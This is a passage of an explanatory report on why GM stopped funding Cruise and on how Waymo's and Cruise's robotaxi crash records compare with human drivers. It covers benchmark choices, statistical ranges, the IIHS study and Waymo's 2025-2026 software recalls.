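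These changes might have got the facts to regulators on the first day, but they would not have made the cars safer, which was outside the firm's remit. Luu's source was generally skeptical of this approach, saying these industries reward compliance and give companies no credit for doing more than the rules require.

### Why GM stopped funding Cruise

GM kept funding Cruise after the crash, agreeing by June 2024 to put in another $850 million so that Cruise could resume testing, according to a headline on EVMagz.

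Six months later, on 10 December, GM stopped funding the robotaxis and moved Cruise's engineers to its work on driver assistance for personal cars. GM (2024) cited the time and resources needed to expand the business. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* reported that the company also cited growing competition. Barra told analysts that deploying, maintaining and growing a robotaxi business would take "quite a bit of capital", according to RetailWire's *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans* (2024). GM also said running a taxi fleet was not its core business.

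Cruise was expensive for GM even apart from the crash. More than $10 billion had gone into Cruise since 2016, Rivard (2024) reported in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise*. GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year by leaving, according to S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise's robo-taxi development*. The $150 million in annual revenue that Cruise was reportedly seeking in 2023 would have covered less than a sixth of that amount.

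Koopman thinks one bad crash can ruin a company. Cruise's crash and the way the company handled it led directly to the suspension, the penalties, the departures and the halt to driverless service in every city. They also set Cruise back by more than a year while Waymo kept growing, so the competition GM cited was partly a result of the crash. But they did not create the need for so much capital, and a parent company willing to keep funding Cruise could have let it try again. GM might have pulled out eventually anyway. Its internal discussions, which Quinn Emanuel's report leaves out, might show whether it already had doubts about the cost before October 2023.

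## What the crash statistics and Waymo's later record show

Crash rates cover the millions of miles the two fleets drove, not only the crash of 2 October 2023. They favor Waymo, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which crashes are counted and whom it is compared with.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. The human benchmark is the crash rate of people driving on comparable roads.

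Crash counts for robotaxis and human drivers rarely use the same definition of a crash. Until June 2025, NHTSA's Standing General Order required companies to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Counts for human drivers come mostly from police reports, which California requires only for crashes that cause injury or more than $1,000 in damage. People also fail to report many crashes that they should. According to Waymo, NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Comparing the raw counts therefore makes robotaxis look worse than they are. To correct for this, researchers either add an estimate of the missing human crashes or count only the robotaxi crashes that a person would have reported.

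Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and both companies kept their driverless cars off freeways in 2023. A fair benchmark therefore leaves out human freeway driving too.

Mileage is the hardest number to get because federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a statement from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, says Waymo gives its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not. California was a partial exception, since the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collected mileage from Waymo's and Cruise's passenger programs.

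### How little one crash can show

The dragging alone does not show that Cruise's cars were more dangerous than Waymo's. Cruise had driven about 5 million miles by then, according to a company statement in Fortune (2023). The closest comparable figure for Waymo is the 7.1 million driverless miles through October 2023 that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analyzed for the company in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*. Waymo had three injury crashes in those miles. Understanding AI's *New data shows Waymo crashes a lot less than human drivers* describes one as a pileup after a Waymo car braked for a fallen branch, and says that in the other two, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. None involved a pedestrian.

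Small counts like these fit a wide range of true rates. A 95% range excludes any rate so high or so low that the actual count would have been a one-in-forty fluke. Suppose Waymo's true rate implied an average of *m* pedestrian injuries over 7.1 million miles. The chance of seeing none would be e^(−*m*), which falls to 2.5% when *m* is 3.69. The top of Waymo's range is therefore:

3.69 ÷ 7.1 ≈ 0.52 injuries per million miles

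Waymo's range starts at zero. The same method gives Cruise, which had one injury in 5 million miles, a range of about 0.005 to 1.1 injuries per million miles. Waymo's range lies almost entirely inside Cruise's, so this crash alone is not enough to rank the fleets.

Cruise's count of one pedestrian injury may be too low. NHTSA recorded injuries in three of Cruise's five collisions with pedestrians, though it did not say whether all three cars were driverless. If they were, Cruise's range becomes 0.12 to 1.75, which still overlaps Waymo's, but overlap is a crude test. Cruise drove 41% of the two fleets' combined miles, so if the fleets had been equally risky, all three injuries would have involved Cruise cars only about 7% of the time. This weakly suggests a real difference, but Waymo drove 5.3 million of its miles around Phoenix, where its cars encountered far fewer pedestrians.

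### The two records in 2023

We can learn more from ordinary crashes because they are more common. A month before the dragging, Lee (2023), in *Are self-driving cars already safer than human drivers?*, reviewed reports of 102 driverless crashes over roughly 6 million miles. Waymo had 39 in a little over 2 million miles and Cruise had 63 in about 4 million, so they crashed at similar rates. Most of the 102 crashes were low-speed collisions that another driver caused.

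The fleets differed in their more serious crashes. Waymo's clear mistakes all involved parked vehicles or objects such as shopping carts. Cruise cars misjudged a turning vehicle, cut off another car while changing lanes and ran into the back of a bus. Vehicles running red lights had hit Cruise cars five times, including the fire truck in August, but had never hit a Waymo. Lee suspected that Waymo's software was more cautious at intersections, though Cruise also drove more at night and in San Francisco. He concluded that Waymo's cars were safer than Cruise's, and that Cruise's were probably safer than a human driver, "but it's a closer call".

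An academic study funded by the California DMV found a much larger gap between the fleets. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, Chen and Shladover (2024) compared crashes in San Francisco and found 14 for Waymo in about 995,000 miles and 44 for Cruise in 727,000. Waymo's rate of 14.1 crashes per million miles was close to the 15.5 reported for Uber's human drivers, while Cruise's rate of 60.5 was about four times as high as Uber's. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to settle whether the cars were safer than human drivers.

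Their crash rate for Cruise is probably much too high. They took its mileage from reports to the CPUC, but worked out its crash total from NHTSA's data, which covers all driverless driving. Cruise said it had passed a million driverless miles by February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco, so the 727,000 miles they counted through August cannot be complete.

Cruise's comparison with human drivers had the opposite bias. In April 2023 the company announced that in their first million miles its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers, and 73% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury. It later raised these figures to 65% and 74% in *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. The benchmark came from a study of 5.6 million miles of driving that two university institutes did for Cruise. They estimated that human drivers had one crash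 per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. Chen and Shladover objected that the institutes may have counted some crashes twice and had chosen the higher of two estimates for the city. Cruise reported 36 collisions in its first million miles, which is well below 65 but more than twice the rate Uber's drivers reported.

*Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), provides counts that make a better ranking possible. It identifies crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. Through the end of 2023, Cruise's driverless cars had 41 such crashes and Waymo's had 17. The researchers did not calculate a rate for Cruise because they had no mileage for it, but the company's own figure of 5 million miles allows a rough one.

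| Crashes per million miles, to 2023 | Waymo | Cruise | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes, from Lee's counts | About 19 | About 16 | Not given |
| All reported crashes in San Francisco, from Chen and Shladover | 14.1 | 60.5 | 15.5 (Uber) |
| Crashes worth telling the police about, from Teoh and colleagues' counts | 1.7 | 8.2 | 2.7 (San Francisco area, 2023) |

On the last measure, the 95% ranges are 1.0 to 2.7 for Waymo and 5.9 to 11.1 for Cruise, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Location explains part of it, but Cruise's rate was also higher within San Francisco. Waymo had 6 such crashes there in 2.5 million miles, or 2.4 per million. Cruise had 32, which would be 6.4 per million even if it had driven all 5 million of its miles in the city.

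Cruise's night driving may explain some of the rest, and its mileage is a rounded figure that came from the company while it was defending itself. Teoh and colleagues judged that Cruise's cars were not the main cause of 32 of their 41 crashes. Even so, these counts are the best evidence that Cruise had a worse record than Waymo before the dragging. They also cast doubt on Cruise's claim to be safer than San Francisco's human drivers.

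In Waymo's study of its first 7.1 million miles, published in December 2023, Kusano and colleagues reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, and 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, compared with 4.68. David Zuby, the chief research officer of IIHS, told Understanding AI that the true human rate probably lay between Waymo's estimates of it with and without an adjustment for unreported crashes. Waymo's own crash rate was lower than both estimates.

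### The IIHS study of 50 million miles

The IIHS study is the strongest evidence on Waymo from outside the company. Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with a person driving, which left 736 incidents across all companies. All three researchers coded the written descriptions, and at least two had to agree on each decision. They compared Waymo's driverless crashes with police-reported crashes by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways.

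| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The slightly worse result in Austin is based on only two crashes, which are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 13 per million. The San Francisco result matters more, because Waymo's 35% advantage there is much smaller than in Phoenix or Los Angeles.

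The main weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions. Nearly all the descriptions in the federal data had something blacked out, and some were blacked out entirely. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify the same kind of descriptions and found that they often omit facts recorded elsewhere on the form. In 46% of the crashes where the form named a police agency, the description didn't mention police and the model classified the crash as too minor to report.

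Teoh and colleagues checked for this problem. According to the forms, police were involved in 16% of the incidents the researchers had judged too minor to count. If that share applied to Waymo's driverless cars and every such incident belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would rise to about 2.3 per million, still 44% below the human rate. The researchers think their count was actually too high, because police were involved in only 68% of the crashes they had confidently classed as reportable.

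Empty cars also make Waymo's injury figures look better, because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody in them. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often robotaxi and human crashes cause injuries. It does not affect the overall crash rate. An empty robotaxi is as dangerous as a full one to people outside it, but having fewer people at risk is a real benefit to the public unless robotaxis add traffic.

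### Waymo's latest figures

Waymo has grown so fast that the IIHS study now covers only a small part of its record. The company drove 9 million driverless miles in 2023 and 40 million in 2024. By June 2026 its total was 271.3 million, including more than 90 million in the previous six months.

According to Waymo's own analysis of those miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The last figure represents about 3 crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 58. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes against a predicted 169.

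Waymo employees choose the methods as well as supplying the mileage data, and the choice of benchmark makes a large difference. In San Francisco, Waymo compares itself with a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. The IIHS figure for the San Francisco area, from Teoh and colleagues, is 1.27. Waymo's benchmark includes an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time, while the IIHS figure includes Oakland and other surrounding areas. Both approaches are defensible. Waymo's injury crash rate there is 90% lower than the human rate by its own method and 76% lower by the IIHS one.

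Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. A study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo published that study too, using data from the reinsurer Swiss Re.

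### The remaining doubts

Some researchers and journalists are still unconvinced. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) answers "We Don't Know". Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Smith similarly told Lee in 2023 that the companies do not drive a representative sample of miles.

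These objections do more to limit where the results apply than to undermine them. Waymo's comparison covers five metropolitan areas and uses benchmarks for surface streets, so it provides little evidence about freeways or about newer markets such as Houston and Dallas, where Waymo opened its service to everyone in August 2026. The average driver benchmark also includes people who are drunk or distracted, so Waymo could be safer than average without being as safe as a careful driver.

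The largest gap in the evidence is on deaths. At the rate in the IIHS data, human drivers would have only about one fatal crash in 50 million miles, so Waymo's record of none in that study means little. Waymo's later analysis covers far more miles but combines deaths with serious injuries. Zuby warned in 2023 against using minor crashes to predict deaths, because many fatal crashes are "completely bizarre" and automated cars may fail in ways that people do not.

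### How open Waymo has been

Waymo deserves much of the credit it gets for publishing data. Anyone can download its driverless miles by location, the federal identification number of each crash, the benchmarks and earlier versions of the files (Waymo, 2025). Outsiders can check Waymo's calculations or use another method, as IIHS did. Zuby has praised this openness and said he hopes other companies will follow.

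Most of that openness came after Cruise's collapse. Waymo had reported on its first million miles in February 2023, but its 7.1-million-mile study appeared that December, and The Verge covered the launch of its regular data site in September 2024. Cruise had also published a report on its first million miles and a catalog of its collisions. So in 2023 the companies differed less in what they chose to publish than it later seemed.

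Waymo has also fought to keep safety information private. In January 2022 it sued the California DMV to stop the release of parts of its permit application, including details of how its cars handle emergencies, arguing that they were trade secrets. A Sacramento court granted it a preliminary injunction the next month. Chen and Shladover complained that the CPUC had let both companies black out most of the data they gave it. After a Waymo test car killed a dog in May 2023, the company said that neither its software nor a human could have avoided the animal. Lee noted that Waymo had not released enough information for anyone to verify this.

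Waymo is most open with statistics that show its cars doing well, and it releases much less of the evidence an outsider would need to judge a particular failure.

### Recalls in 2025 and 2026

Crash rates also don't measure dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. Two sets of recalls show how Waymo and its regulators have dealt with such driving.

NHTSA documented Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin driving past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, saying it had finished installing the fix on 17 November and reporting no collisions. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo had disclosed the defect and acted on it, but the fix appears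 to have been inadequate.

The other problem was closed freeway lanes. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that Waymo issued a recall earlier in 2026 after its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the DMV acted because three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic.

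Waymo filed two more recalls within days of the ban, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo called them voluntary and a standard part of its approach to safety, and said the closed-lane problem had caused no collisions or injuries. The timing makes it hard to believe the company acted entirely on its own initiative. In *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Hale (2026) counted 11 entries into closed lanes and reported that Waymo was keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a final fix.
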